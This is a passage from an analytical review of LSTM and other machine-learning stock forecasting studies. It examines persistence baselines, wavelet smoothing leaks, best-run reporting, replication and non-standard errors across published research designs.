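With the extra two years, which include the COVID-19 crash and recovery, the one-layer network went from slightly worse than the historical average to better than it. It also overtook the four-layer network, though the networks with two and three layers stayed first and second. By mean squared error, however, all five networks did worse on the longer test because returns became more volatile. The one-layer network's error rose from 0.0058 to 0.0075.

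A change of test period can hide the expected effect of a leak. In *Stock Price Forecasting and Hypothesis Testing Using Neural Networks* (2019), a one-layer network had a mean squared error of about 0.06 with a random split and 0.04 with a chronological one, although the leak in a random split should normally lower the error. The paper attributes the lower chronological error to the smaller test set, but a smaller set does not by itself lower an average. More likely, the prices in the chronological test set, from 2016 onwards, were easier to forecast than a random sample from the whole series.

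Some forecasts depend much less on the test period. *Universal features of price formation in financial markets* (2018) forecasts the direction of the next price move from very short-term trading data. The network was trained on data from January 2014 to May 2015. Without retraining, it was about as accurate in early 2017 as in the summer of 2015 on 500 shares that were not in its training data. Patterns in how orders move prices from moment to moment may last longer than patterns in daily returns, and such frequent data also provide far more test cases.

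## Missing baselines, smoothed targets and reporting only the best run

A researcher who has avoided leakage still has to decide what to compare the network with, which series to score it against and which of its runs to report. Sitaula and Opitz argue that common choices on these points explain much of the advantage earlier studies found for deep networks. In their S&P 500 benchmark, they included the persistence forecast as a baseline, scored every model against actual closing prices and averaged each network's results over 30 runs.

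### Persistence beats every model

The benchmark compares LSTMs with simple recurrent networks, which pass a hidden state from day to day but have no gates and no separate memory. Sitaula and Opitz tested 12 layouts of each. For each layout, they chose the optimiser, learning rate and batch size on the validation set, then trained the network 30 times from different random weights, for 720 runs in all. Over the test period, September 2021 to July 2025, persistence has an RMSE of 53.16 index points. The table gives the mean and standard deviation of each network's RMSE, with the selected learning rate.

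| Hidden units per layer | LSTM: rate | LSTM: RMSE | Simple network: rate | Simple network: RMSE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.001 | 54.48 ± 0.51 | 0.01 | 56.78 ± 0.70 |
| 30 | 0.001 | 54.06 ± 0.56 | 0.1 | 56.69 ± 0.93 |
| 50 | 0.1 | 55.75 ± 0.78 | 0.1 | 56.27 ± 0.83 |
| 100 | 0.1 | 55.63 ± 0.82 | 0.1 | 57.18 ± 1.66 |
| 150 | 0.001 | 55.37 ± 0.91 | 0.1 | 58.79 ± 7.06 |
| 200 | 0.1 | 56.81 ± 1.40 | 0.01 | 56.16 ± 2.73 |
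| 10, 5 | 0.001 | 55.44 ± 0.77 | 0.001 | 56.12 ± 0.61 |
| 20, 10 | 0.001 | 55.42 ± 0.75 | 0.001 | 55.61 ± 0.66 |
| 50, 20 | 0.001 | 55.21 ± 0.79 | 0.001 | 55.27 ± 0.83 |
| 100, 50 | 0.1 | 57.41 ± 1.14 | 0.001 | 54.71 ± 0.61 |
| 150, 100 | 0.001 | 54.41 ± 0.50 | 0.001 | 55.04 ± 0.69 |
| 100, 50, 20 | 0.001 | 56.09 ± 0.97 | 0.001 | 53.97 ± 0.31 |

None of the 24 averages is below the persistence score of 53.16. The three-layer simple network comes closest at 53.97, and the best LSTM averages 54.06. The LSTM's average over 30 runs is accurate to about 0.1 points, so luck in training can't explain its gap of 0.90. Luck in the test period still could, since Sitaula and Opitz found no clear difference from persistence when they ran significance tests on averaged forecasts.

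Five linear regressions did no better, with RMSEs from 54.63 to 55.19. Sitaula and Opitz suggest that a linear formula doesn't suit the market's behaviour and that estimating weights for eight extra inputs adds noise. Of these two explanations, only the noise can account for the regressions doing worse than persistence, because persistence is also a linear formula, with a weight of 1 on today's close and 0 on everything else.

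The correlation $R$ is no help in ranking the models. It is 0.9973 for persistence and between 0.9967 and 0.9972 for the networks.

Sitaula and Opitz see a small benefit from depth in the simple networks, at least with cautious settings. But the search selected a learning rate of 0.001 for all six deeper networks and 0.01 or 0.1 for all six single-layer ones, so the table doesn't separate the effect of depth from that of learning rate. The rate seems to matter in the LSTMs, where the eight with a rate of 0.001 average 55.06 and the four with 0.1 average 56.40. The higher rate did better on the validation set but worse on the test set, perhaps because the validation set began around the COVID-19 crash of March 2020.

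### What a missing baseline hides

If the persistence baseline were left out, the same results would look like a modest success for the LSTM, whose average error is 1% below that of the best linear regression and 4% below that of the 50-unit simple network. But the LSTM is 1.7% worse than persistence, which needs no training.

Papers that name persistence as the benchmark also need to report results against it. In *WaVeFuse*, Bohra and Vijay (2026) combine convolutional and LSTM layers with a transformer to forecast four share indices. They define their significance test as a comparison with persistence, and write that it protects against the illusion of accuracy that price levels create. However, the table of test results compares WaVeFuse with XGBoost, and the main error table compares it with three other networks.

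XGBoost can be a weak baseline for forecasting price levels. Its decision trees combine values learned from training prices, so they can't follow an index far above its previous peak, whereas a persistence forecast does so automatically. WaVeFuse's lead has the highest test statistic on the DAX, a German index that reached new highs in late 2023, during the test period.

### How smoothing makes the target easier

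Many studies smooth prices before training to remove noise, often with a wavelet transform, which splits a series into a slow-moving part and successively finer details. The simplest, the Haar wavelet, takes the days in pairs and records each pair's average and the two days' distance from it. Closes of 5,000 and 5,040 become an average of 5,020 and a distance of 20. Smoothing sets small distances to zero, so both days become 5,020.

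This causes two problems. The smoothed price for the first day already includes half of the next day's rise, so using it as an input leaks future information. Smoothing also removes the day-to-day moves the network is supposed to forecast, so if the test prices are smoothed too, the score measures performance on an easier task.

Sitaula and Opitz accept smoothing the training target, because a network trained on smoothed prices can still be tested fairly on actual ones. They object to smoothing the test target, which they estimate can lower the RMSE by 10 to 20 points. They don't report an experiment that measures this effect, but a random walk gives an idea of its size.

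Suppose that the smoothed price is a centred three-day average, $s_t = (y_{t-1} + y_t + y_{t+1})/3$. If the forecaster predicts tomorrow's smoothed price using only today's close, the error is

$$s_{t+1} - y_t = \frac{2\varepsilon_{t+1} + \varepsilon_{t+2}}{3},$$

with a standard deviation of $\sqrt5\,\sigma/3$, or about 0.75 times that of a daily move. If the forecaster repeats today's smoothed price instead, the error is $(\varepsilon_t + \varepsilon_{t+1} + \varepsilon_{t+2})/3$, with a standard deviation of $\sigma/\sqrt3$. The table applies these formulas to daily moves of 53.16 points.

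| Series used for scoring | Forecast | RMSE (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Actual close | Today's close | 53.2 |
| Centred three-day average | Today's close | 39.6 |
| Centred three-day average | Today's centred average | 30.7 |
| Average of the latest three days | Two known closes, plus today's close in place of tomorrow's | 17.7 |

None of these forecasts involves any skill. The 30.7 result depends on future information, since today's centred average includes tomorrow's close. A smoother that uses only past data can inflate the score even more, as in the 17.7 result, because two of the three closes in tomorrow's three-day average are already known today.

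Smoothing can also inflate directional accuracy. If two normally distributed changes have an average of zero and a correlation of $\rho$, their signs agree with probability

$$\frac12 + \frac{\arcsin\rho}{\pi}.$$

Consecutive changes in a centred three-day average share two of their three daily moves, so their correlation is 2/3 and their signs agree 73% of the time. The latest change in the average also has the same sign as tomorrow's move in the actual close 70% of the time, because tomorrow's move is one of the three daily moves it contains.

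### Smoothing in published studies

Bohra and Vijay report directional accuracy between 70.5% and 78.3%, about what these formulas give for forecasts without skill. That doesn't prove that smoothing produced their result. They define their measures using actual closing prices, and smooth the training and validation data separately. But their training target is the smoothed close, and they smooth each block of data as a whole, so a day's smoothed price can depend on later days in that block. Whether the reported accuracy is genuine depends on how they smoothed the test days, which they don't specify in their step-by-step procedure.

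Their smoothing is also strong. It removes any detail smaller than $\sqrt{2\ln T}$ times the details' estimated standard deviation, where $T$ is the number of days. For a training window of 1,260 days, the threshold is about 3.8 standard deviations, so the smoothing removes almost all ordinary day-to-day movement.

*Enhancing stock index prediction*, published in January 2025, applies a three-level Haar wavelet to S&P 500 closes from 2008 to 2016 before passing them to an LSTM. The three levels group the days into blocks of eight. If smoothing removed all the detail, the smoothed price on the first day of each block would depend on the closes of the next seven days.

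The choice of wavelet can be just as hard to justify. *Forecasting stock prices with long-short term memory neural network* compares four wavelets by how closely the smoothed prices match the originals, and picks the one with the lowest RMSE (the four range from 13.99 to 17.75). By that criterion, no smoothing would be best, with an RMSE of zero. The comparison also doesn't measure whether smoothing improves a forecast.

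In *Prediction of financial time series using LSTM and data denoising methods*, Tang, Fan and colleagues (2021) conclude that smoothing greatly improves an LSTM's forecasts of the Dow Jones index. Such a comparison is fair only if the networks with and without smoothing are tested against the same actual prices, and if no smoothed input uses later prices.

Sitaula and Opitz's example of the practice is *A deep learning framework for financial time series using stacked autoencoders* (Bao, Yue and Rao, 2017). Bao, Yue and Rao found that networks with a wavelet step produced forecasts closer to the actual trading data than a plain LSTM did. If "actual" means unsmoothed, the scoring was sound, but the smoothed inputs may still have included later prices.

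### The study behind the benchmark's design

Sitaula and Opitz took their economic and technical inputs and their five-day window from *Predicting stock market index using LSTM* (Bhandari, Rimal and colleagues, 2022). In that study, an LSTM with one layer forecast the S&P 500 better than deeper LSTMs.

Bohra and Vijay report that the study smoothed its data with a one-level Haar wavelet and that its best network had 150 units and an RMSE of 49.83. They describe the smoothing as hard thresholding, which removes small details and leaves large ones unchanged. On a random walk with daily moves of 53.16 points, removing every detail at that level from the test target would lower the best achievable RMSE to 46.0, or to 42.0 if the forecaster also had today's smoothed price. Smoothing would therefore lower the RMSE by at most about 7 to 11 points, and by less if the largest moves remained.

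It isn't clear whether any of this applies to the 49.83. Neither Bohra and Vijay nor Sitaula and Opitz say whether the smoothing extended to the test prices, or whether the figure is an average or the result of a single run. Bohra and Vijay mention a Welch's $t$-test, which compares the averages of two groups of results. This suggests that Bhandari and colleagues trained each design several times and compared averages, which would be better practice than comparing the best runs. The Bhandari study is therefore a doubtful example of best-run reporting, and its RMSE is far above the 34 points that Sitaula and Opitz give for the three practices combined.

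### The lowest of N runs

Reporting the lowest of several errors exploits luck in the same way as choosing settings on the test set. Suppose that the RMSEs of $N$ independent runs are normally distributed with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $s$. The expected lowest value is

$$E[\min] = \mu - a_N s, \qquad a_N = N\int_{-\infty}^{\infty} z\,\phi(z)\,\Phi(z)^{N-1}\,dz,$$

where $\phi$ is the density of the standard normal distribution and $\Phi(z)$ is the probability of a value below $z$. The number $a_N$ is the expected highest of $N$ standard normal draws, and by symmetry the lowest is equally far below the mean. The last column applies the formula to the 30-unit LSTM, with $\mu = 54.06$ and $s = 0.56$.

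| Runs | $a_N$ | Expected lowest RMSE |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 54.06 |
| 5 | 1.16 | 53.41 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 53.20 |
| 30 | 2.04 | 52.92 |

A researcher who reported only the best of 30 runs would therefore expect to beat persistence by about a quarter of a point, even though the network is on average 0.90 points worse than persistence. Each run has about a 5.4% chance of beating persistence. The chance that at least one run beats it is just over half after 13 runs and 81% after 30.

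Best-run reporting can also reverse a ranking, because it favours networks whose results vary more. The three-layer simple network has a lower average RMSE than the LSTM, but its standard deviation is only 0.31, so its best of 30 runs should be about 53.34. The LSTM would appear better by 0.4 points. Sitaula and Opitz trained this three-layer design with ten seeds for their averaged forecasts, which gives a small check on the formula. With a standard deviation of 0.37, the expected lowest RMSE was about 53.40, and the actual lowest was 53.24.

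Persistence gives the same forecast every time, so picking the best of several runs cannot improve it. Comparing it with a neural network's best run can therefore tilt the result toward the network. *Inflation forecasting with attention based transformer neural networks* (2023), which forecasts consumer prices rather than shares, gives its transformer the lowest error in 8 of 16 comparisons with methods that include a random walk. That count uses the best of ten runs, though the paper also reports the average of the ten.

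Reporting a single run avoids this selection but leaves the variation between runs unknown. Bohra and Vijay used seed 42 throughout, so their results can't show how much of WaVeFuse's roughly 11% lead over the transformer depends on that seed.

### Why the luckiest run was not much luckier

The lowest RMSE among the 180 runs of single-layer simple networks was 52.99, just below the persistence baseline. The formula for normally distributed results predicts much lower minimums for some of these networks. For example, the 150-unit network has a standard deviation of 7.06, so its best of 30 runs should be around 44. Its results therefore can't be normally distributed, and the large standard deviation must come mainly from runs with very high errors.

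There is a good reason why runs can fail by a wide margin but never succeed by one. Write a forecast as today's price plus a deviation $d_t$. Its mean squared error over $n$ test days, minus that of persistence, is

$$\overline{d_t^2} - 2\,\overline{d_t\,\varepsilon_{t+1}},$$

where the bars denote averages over the test days. The first term always counts against the forecast. If the network has no skill, the other term averages zero, but in a finite test some of the deviations will match the market's moves by luck. If $D$ is the typical size of a deviation, luck of $z$ standard deviations changes the difference to $D^2 - 2z\sigma D/\sqrt n$. This is lowest when $D = z\sigma/\sqrt n$, where it equals $-z^2\sigma^2/n$.

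With 966 days and $\sigma = 53.16$, luck of 2.5 standard deviations can lower the RMSE to 52.99 at best, and luck that good occurs in about one run in 160. Reaching 52.99 also requires the forecast to stay within about four points of today's price, and a typical single-layer simple network strayed by about 18. The run that scored 52.99 therefore probably came unusually close to learning persistence and was also lucky.

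The same limit applies to the LSTM, so its expected best of 52.92 may be slightly too low. Reporting only the best run can make a poor network look about as good as persistence on a random walk, but it can't produce the improvements of 30% or more that Sitaula and Opitz mention unless the target also changes.

### Which effects the audit measured

| Practice | Stated effect on RMSE | Basis |
|---|---|---|
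| Scoring against smoothed prices | 10 to 20 points lower | No reported experiment |
| Leaving out persistence | None, but hides the failure to beat it | Measured for all 24 networks and five regressions |
| Reporting the lowest of 10 to 30 runs | 1 to 3 points lower | Measured spread between runs, and one reported minimum |
| All three together | From about 55 to about 34 points | No reported experiment |

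The estimate for best-run reporting is reasonable. With 30 runs, the formula gives a drop of 1.0 to 2.9 points for the 12 LSTMs. The fall from 55 to 34 is also possible, since 34 lies between the 30.7 and 39.6 points of the random-walk example. But that 21-point drop is close to the combined maximum of the separate estimates, and nearly all of it would have to come from smoothing. Sitaula and Opitz write in their introduction that each practice alone can change the RMSE by an order of magnitude. Their estimates contradict this, and leaving out a baseline can't change a model's RMSE.

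The benchmark has other inconsistencies. The stated search covers three optimisers, Adam, Nadam and AdamW, but six of the 24 selected configurations use RMSprop and none uses Adam. RMSprop may have replaced Adam in the actual search, but someone repeating the study would have to guess. Sitaula and Opitz also promise the lowest RMSE for each network, but their tables give only averages and standard deviations.

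More seriously, the three-layer simple network has an average of 53.97 ± 0.31 in the results table and 54.62 ± 0.64 in the text below it. If the text is right, the 30-unit LSTM is the best network. Persistence outperforms every network whichever figure is correct.

The networks' steady accuracy above their training range is harder to explain. The index stood near 4,500 when the training period ended and passed 6,000 during the test. Sitaula and Opitz's 12 average LSTM errors all lie between 54 and 58 points, while in Uzzal and Ślepaczuk's similar test, the LSTM's error ranged from 35 to 309 points depending on one setting. A network that forecast the daily change and added it to today's close could easily stay this accurate, but Sitaula and Opitz describe forecasting the level directly.

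### Other targets may be more predictable

The inputs may still contain useful information, even though the forecasts of index levels failed to beat persistence. A network that forecasts the level must first reproduce today's price, and any inaccuracy in doing so adds to its error. If the 30-unit LSTM's deviations from today's price are pure noise, an RMSE of 54.06 implies they are typically about 10 points. A network that forecasts the return could match persistence by predicting zero every day, and anything it learned beyond that would be a gain. Sitaula and Opitz suggest returns, volatility, direction or more frequent data as better targets.

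Volatility is a promising target because calm and turbulent days tend to cluster. *Implementation of deep learning models in predicting ESG index volatility* (Bhandari, Pokhrel and colleagues, 2024) found that a single-layer LSTM with relatively few units predicted it better than more complex networks did. But volatility forecasts need a baseline too. If a study measures volatility over the latest 20 days, consecutive values share 19 days. Their correlation would be about 0.95 even if the size of each day's move were unrelated to the size of the previous day's, so using today's value as the forecast would again look accurate.

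Ranking stocks avoids the problem of price levels, and Döbelt's networks had some success with it, at least before trading costs. A suitable baseline for rankings is a simple trading rule or a set of random portfolios like the one Lin and colleagues used.

Even a useful forecasting skill could go unnoticed when accuracy is measured by RMSE on index levels. If daily moves are roughly normal, Zhang's formula implies that predicting the right direction on 55% of days would lower the RMSE only from 53.16 to about 52.99. The luckiest of the 180 simple networks had the same score, and the improvement is less than a third of the standard deviation between runs of the best LSTM.

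## Why results from different studies are hard to compare

Suppose two papers forecast the next day's close of the same index. Paper A reports an RMSE of 20 points, and Paper B, which tests on later years, reports 50. The index was much higher during Paper B's test period, so its larger RMSE doesn't necessarily mean its method is worse.

| | Paper A | Paper B |
|---|---|---|
| RMSE (points) | 20 | 50 |
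| Average index level | 1,000 | 5,000 |
| RMSE as a share of the level | 2.0% | 1.0% |
| RMSE of persistence on the same days | 19 | 50.5 |
| RMSE divided by that of persistence | 1.05 | 0.99 |

Paper B's error is half of Paper A's as a share of the index level. That measure doesn't account for how volatile the market was, so the last row shows each error divided by the error of a persistence forecast, which repeats today's price. Paper A's network has an error 5% larger than persistence, while Paper B's is 1% smaller.

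The two corrections can rank the papers differently. If Paper A's test days had been slightly more turbulent, with a persistence RMSE of 21 points, its ratio would be 0.95 and it would rank ahead again, although its error would still be 2% of the index.

The same reversal occurs with real S&P 500 forecasts. Uzzal and Ślepaczuk's best LSTM had an RMSE of 34.98 points in a test that began in 2016, and Sitaula and Opitz's best averaged 54.06 points in one that began in 2021. But the first was 28% worse than an ARIMA model on the same days, while the second was only 1.7% worse than persistence. ARIMA and persistence are different benchmarks, but their errors on index levels should be too similar to explain this gap.

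Some studies report errors in rescaled units instead of index points. If a researcher rescales an index that ranged from 1,000 to 6,000 so that it runs from 0 to 1, an error of 50 points becomes 0.01.

Dividing a model's error by the persistence error removes most of these problems of scale, but one market period may still be more predictable than another. Researchers therefore have to test two methods on the same days to find out which is better.

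### What differs between published studies

Four of the studies described so far show how little two forecasting papers may have in common.

| | Sitaula and Opitz | Kashif and Ślepaczuk | Döbelt | Saidd |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast | Level of the S&P 500 | Levels of three share indices | Which S&P 500 shares will beat the median | Prices of 12 currencies, cryptocurrencies and indices |
| Horizon | 1 day | 1 day | 1 day | 4 or 24 hours |
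| Trading costs | None | 0.1% | 0.02% per purchase or sale | None |
| Results per configuration | 30 runs | 1 | 1 | 3 runs |
| Main score | RMSE | Risk-adjusted return | Accuracy and Sharpe ratio | RMSE |

The studies differ in their inputs, test periods and tuning effort. Only two use the same main metric, and those two forecast over different horizons.

Weiwei Jiang's *Applications of deep learning in stock market prediction* covers 124 papers, mostly from 2017 to 2019. Of these, 54 forecast daily prices and 52 forecast the daily direction. The price forecasts are typically reported with an error and the direction forecasts with an accuracy, and there is no general way to convert one into the other. Most of the papers use a single market.

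About 30 papers report RMSE and about 30 report MAPE, which, unlike RMSE, accounts for differences in price level. Only four report Theil's U, one version of which divides the model's error by the error of a persistence forecast. Among papers that test a trading strategy, about 30 give a return, but only ten give a Sharpe ratio, which adjusts the return for risk. Jiang adds that researchers often omit or simplify trading costs.

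Studies also differ in the software they use to simulate trading. *Implementation Risk in Portfolio Backtesting* (2026) runs the same 15 strategies on five simulation programs. One strategy has no trading costs and serves as a control. If all five programs give the same result for it, any differences in the other results must come from how the programs calculate costs. For most strategies, the five curves of average portfolio value look almost identical on a chart, so software is probably a minor source of disagreement in most cases.

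### How often researchers share code and data

Researchers who have the original code can overcome many of these differences by running the method on their own data. Jiang found public code for only 8 of the 124 papers and a link to the dataset for 14. Only four papers had both.

Missing data is often a smaller problem than missing code. At least 25 of the papers mention Yahoo Finance, which provides free historical prices. However, data providers may adjust past prices for later dividends and share splits, so a new download might not match the original exactly. Without the code, readers have to guess more, especially when authors describe their settings inconsistently, as Michańków and colleagues did with their learning rate.

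These counts describe papers from seven or more years ago, and sharing may have become more common. Coqueret (2024), in *Forking paths in financial economics*, notes that most major finance and economics journals now enforce policies on sharing data and code. But none of the journals Coqueret lists is among the nine that Jiang names as the main sources of stock-prediction papers. Those nine are mostly computing and engineering journals, such as *Expert Systems with Applications*, so the finance policies may not apply to many LSTM papers.

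### What happens when others rerun a forecast

Jiang checked whether code and data were available but did not rerun the papers. In *The Devil in the Details*, Cakici, Fieberg and colleagues (2025) reran one well-known forecasting method. It comes from Farmer and colleagues (2023), who argued that stock-market returns are mostly unpredictable except in short "pockets" of time. The method uses regressions that give more weight to recent days. It isn't a neural network, but it also requires many choices.

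The original code and data were public. An earlier paper had found a coding error that may have let future information into the forecasts, and Farmer and colleagues published a revised method in 2024. Cakici and colleagues then varied nine choices in the revised method, which gave 19,440 versions. The table shows how three of the changes affected one strategy's annual alpha (the return that exposure to the market doesn't explain).

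| Change to the revised method | Annual alpha |
|---|---|
| None | 4.51% |
| Allow for a time trend when identifying pockets | 1.65% |
| Pull forecasts towards the historical average instead of zero | 1.05% |
| Leave extreme forecasts uncapped | Roughly half |

The three alternatives are ordinary choices, since Farmer and colleagues used all of them in their own 2023 paper. Most of the 19,440 versions did not match the published performance, and most were not significantly more accurate than the historical average return. With trading costs of 0.1%, no strategy had a significant alpha between 1990 and 2016.

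Neural-network portfolios have also done worse in later tests. CXO Advisory's *Reassessing Use of Machine Learning in Stock Portfolio Construction* describes a study that extended earlier results to 2023. The gains weakened, especially after 2020, and came mainly from hard-to-trade shares of small companies. In *The Expected Returns on Machine-Learning Strategies*, Azevedo, Hoegner and Velikov accounted for trading costs, the decline in returns after a predictor is published and the easier trading conditions of recent decades. These adjustments together lowered performance by about 57% on average.

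A weaker result on later data doesn't prove that the original was wrong. *Artificial Intelligence in Equity and Crypto Markets* (2026) cites McLean and Pontiff, who found that a predictor's returns fall after the original sample ends, and especially after publication. The original researchers may have overfitted their data, or investors may have read the paper and traded on the predictor, which reduced its returns.

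Coqueret generates many versions of an analysis and checks whether the published figure lies within their range. Figures from a recent study of stock-market forecasting were mostly plausible, and those from a classic 1973 study of risk and return were reliable, but a 2020 study's estimates of the reward for market risk were only partly realistic. These re-examinations cover too few papers, and too few neural networks, to give a success rate for LSTM forecasts.

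### The non-standard error

A standard error measures how much a result would vary if a researcher repeated the same analysis on a new sample of data. It doesn't include the variation that arises when researchers analyse the same data differently. In *Nonstandard Errors*, Menkveld, Dreber and colleagues (2024) called this variation "nonstandard error" and measured it by asking 164 research teams to test the same six hypotheses on the same data.

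The data were 720 million trade records for futures on the EuroStoxx 50, an index of large European companies, from 2002 to 2018. Write team $j$'s estimate as

$$X_j = e_j + \varepsilon_j,$$

where $e_j$ is the value that the team's method would give with unlimited data, and $\varepsilon_j$ is the sampling error. The non-standard error is the interquartile range of the estimates,

$$\text{NSE} = Q_{0.75}(X) - Q_{0.25}(X),$$

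which is the width of the middle half of the results.

One hypothesis concerned market efficiency, meaning how closely prices follow a random walk. The median team found that efficiency had fallen by 1.1% a year. The non-standard error, which is the interquartile range of the teams' estimates, was 6.7 percentage points. The median standard error was 2.5 points, equivalent to an interquartile range of about 3.4 points, because the interquartile range of a normal distribution is about 1.35 standard deviations. The teams' choices therefore spread the results about twice as widely as sampling error would.

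Much of the disagreement came from reasonable decisions. Teams that compared price movements over seconds and minutes tended to find a decline in efficiency, while some that compared them over days and months found an increase. In a separate survey, most teams underestimated how much their results would differ.

Menkveld and colleagues measured the spread across teams with the interquartile range because some results were extreme. One team's estimate of a +74,491% change a year raised the standard deviation across teams to 5,817.5%. An earlier version of the paper used a different measure that limited the influence of extreme values, and CXO Advisory's *Science as Done by Humans* gives that version's ratio of non-standard to standard error for the same hypothesis as 1.6. The ratio therefore depends on how the researcher measures the spread.

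### 1,056 ways to rank US shares

Researchers can make such comparisons more systematic by running every combination of a fixed set of choices. *Design Choices, Machine Learning, And The Cross-section Of Stock Returns* (Chen, Hanauer and Kalsbach, 2024) does this for models that forecast the next month's return on US shares. Its data run from 1957 to 2021 and cover an average of 2,093 companies a month, with 207 predictors such as past returns and accounting figures.

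They varied seven choices that differ between published studies. Quantpedia's *Design Choices in ML and the Cross-Section of Stock Returns* quotes more of the paper, including some of the effects below.

| Choice | Options | Influence on returns |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithm | Two linear models, two tree-based models, five neural networks and two ensembles, which combine several models | Large: ensembles did best |
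| Target | Return above the risk-free rate, return above the market, or return adjusted for market risk | Large |
| Form of the target | Exact return, or a category such as "outperformer" | Large: exact returns did better |
| Predictors allowed | All, or only those already published at the time | Large: published only, −0.52 points a month |
| Training window | Expanding or rolling | Large: expanding, +0.20 points a month |
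| Preselection of predictors | Yes or no | Small |
| Companies used for training | All, or all except the smallest | Small |

Eleven algorithms, three targets and two options for each of the other five choices give $11 \times 3 \times 2^5 = 1{,}056$ models. Each month from January 1987 to December 2021, a strategy bought the 10% of shares with the highest forecasts and shorted the 10% with the lowest.

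The average monthly return ranged from 0.13% to 1.98%, and the annual Sharpe ratio from 0.08 to 1.82. A dollar invested at the start would have become $0.94 with the worst model and $2,652 with the best. The worst model lost money despite its positive average return because its returns varied so much. A 10% loss followed by a 10% gain, for example, leaves the investor down 1%. These returns are hypothetical and exclude trading costs, according to *Better by design* (2024), a summary by Robeco, the asset manager that employs Hanauer.

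Chen and colleagues found that the non-standard error was 1.59 times the standard error. To see what this means for a reader, suppose both are standard deviations, and treat the design of a published study as a random pick from the 1,056. The total uncertainty is then

$$\sqrt{\text{SE}^2 + (1.59\,\text{SE})^2} = 1.88\,\text{SE}.$$

A return three standard errors above zero normally counts as strong evidence, but it would be only 1.6 of these wider errors above zero.

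Luck in the sample can't explain all of this spread. If two designs have sampling errors with correlation $\rho$, the expected variance across designs is

$$\text{Var}(e) + (1-\rho)\,\text{SE}^2.$$

The second term is the variance due to luck. It is at most $\text{SE}^2$ unless the correlation is negative, which is unlikely for strategies that trade the same shares on similar information. The total variance is $1.59^2 = 2.53$ times $\text{SE}^2$, so at least 60% of it must come from lasting differences between the designs.

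Design choices also affect whether complex models appear to beat simple ones. Non-linear models, including the neural networks, significantly outperformed ordinary linear regression only when the target was the return above the market, when the model forecast exact returns, or when the training window expanded. A researcher who made the opposite choices could find no clear advantage for neural networks.

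All 1,056 models had a positive average return before costs, whatever their design, but the strength of the evidence varies widely. Over 35 years, a Sharpe ratio of 0.08 is only about half a standard error above zero, while a ratio of 1.82 is almost 11 standard errors above.

In *Non-standard errors in portfolio sorts*, Walter, Weber and Weiss found a similar pattern with simpler strategies that rank shares by a single characteristic. They varied 14 choices for each of 40 characteristics. The non-standard errors were larger than the standard errors on average, but the strategies had positive returns in almost every case. In such cases, studies can agree that an effect exists but disagree widely about its size.

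### 1,152 strategies and the smallest companies

Lalwani, Meshram and Jindal asked a similar question but focused on which companies to include and how to build the portfolio. They tested 1,152 strategies based on boosted trees, random forests and neural networks. Quantpedia's *The Impact of Methodological Choices on Machine Learning Portfolios* contains long extracts from their paper.

The choices that mattered most were whether to include very small companies and very cheap shares, and how to weight the shares in the portfolio. Equal weights gave higher average returns than weights based on company size. Equal weighting is a common source of unrealistic results because a tiny company counts as much as Apple, although an investor could buy only a few of its shares before moving the price.

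Lalwani and colleagues found that the gap between neural networks and boosted trees depended on the length of the training window. As the window grew, the neural networks' average return rose from 0.87% to 1.41% a month, while the boosted trees' return rose only from 1.41% to 1.45%. Trees would therefore lead by 0.54 percentage points a month in a study with little training data, but by only 0.04 in a study with a lot. The neural networks needed at least 15 years of data to do as well as boosted trees did with five.

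Chen and colleagues report that the non-standard error in this study was 1.99 times the standard error for portfolios weighted by company size, before costs. They also list ratios of 1.06 and 1.10 from two studies of simpler share portfolios, and 1.55 from a study of cryptocurrencies. Each study varied different choices, so these ratios don't show that machine learning is more sensitive to design than other methods.

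### What the grids show about LSTMs

Neither grid appears to include an LSTM. Chen and colleagues' neural networks have one to five hidden layers but no memory, so they don't process a sequence of days. The models in both grids rank thousands of shares by expected return, whereas many LSTM papers forecast the daily level of a single index. The ratios of 1.59 and 1.99 therefore can't serve as estimates for those papers.

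The non-standard error could be larger for trading returns on a single index. LSTMs require extra design choices, such as the length of the input window, and forecast errors don't average out across many shares when a strategy trades only one index. The non-standard error could be much smaller for the RMSE of price levels, as long as training succeeds, because most of the forecast error comes from market moves that no design can predict.

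In Kashif and Ślepaczuk's results, the plain LSTM's long-short returns on the S&P 500 have a standard deviation of 4.4 points across the five combinations of dropout and batch size. By a rough calculation, the standard error of a single annual return over that test is about 4.5 points, so the ratio of the two is close to 1. Choosing long or short positions by coin toss would produce a similar spread, so unlike the spread in Chen and colleagues' grid, this one doesn't prove that the settings had any lasting effect.

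Two lessons from the grids probably carry over to LSTMs. First, the target deserves as much attention as the network. Quantpedia's *Getting the Target Right in Return Prediction* summarises a study of 35 stock markets by Cakici and Zaremba, in which changing the target from raw returns to standardised returns or ranks nearly tripled predictive accuracy and doubled portfolio returns. Second, a comparison between a neural network and a simpler model holds only for the amount of training data used. Daily LSTM studies often train on a few thousand days of one index, compared with the 1.6 million monthly observations in Chen and colleagues' data.

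### Are all the designs equally defensible?

A grid gives every combination the same weight, including some that careful researchers would reject. If most experts agree that an option is wrong, results from that option inflate the non-standard error without reflecting real disagreement.

Chen and colleagues partly answer this objection by testing only options taken from published studies. But a published option can still be unsound, and many of the 1,056 combinations may never have appeared in a paper.

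The choice of predictors is the clearest example. A model that trains on 1980s data with a predictor discovered in 2005 benefits from hindsight, because researchers published that predictor only after seeing that it had worked. Nobody in the 1980s could have known which 207 predictors would end up in the list, even if an investor might have found that one independently.

A choice between two equally common options whose average results differ by $g$ adds $g^2/4$ to the variance across designs. By this rough calculation, the choice of predictors ($g = 0.52$) adds $0.52^2/4 = 0.068$, while the training window ($g = 0.20$) adds only 0.010.

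The published returns and Sharpe ratios imply standard errors of about 0.18 points a month for the best model and 0.27 for the worst. If the typical standard error lies between these values and the non-standard error is a standard deviation, removing the disagreement about predictors would lower the ratio from 1.59 to

$$\sqrt{1.59^2 - \frac{0.26^2}{\text{SE}^2}},$$

which is between about 0.7 and 1.3. The headline finding that design choices matter 59% more than sampling error may therefore depend on counting hindsight as a legitimate option. Even so, the remaining choices would still produce a spread of roughly the same size as the standard error.

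Lalwani and colleagues found a similar result when they restricted their own grid. They removed the smallest companies and weighted shares by company size, which many researchers would consider more realistic. The non-standard error fell but remained comparable to the standard error.

The experiment by Menkveld and colleagues avoids this problem, since each team chose the analysis it considered best. The teams also had little reason to search for striking results, because everyone who finished the project became a co-author. About a third of the teams had a member who had published in a leading finance or economics journal. Their estimates still varied widely, so mechanical grids don't fully explain the disagreement.

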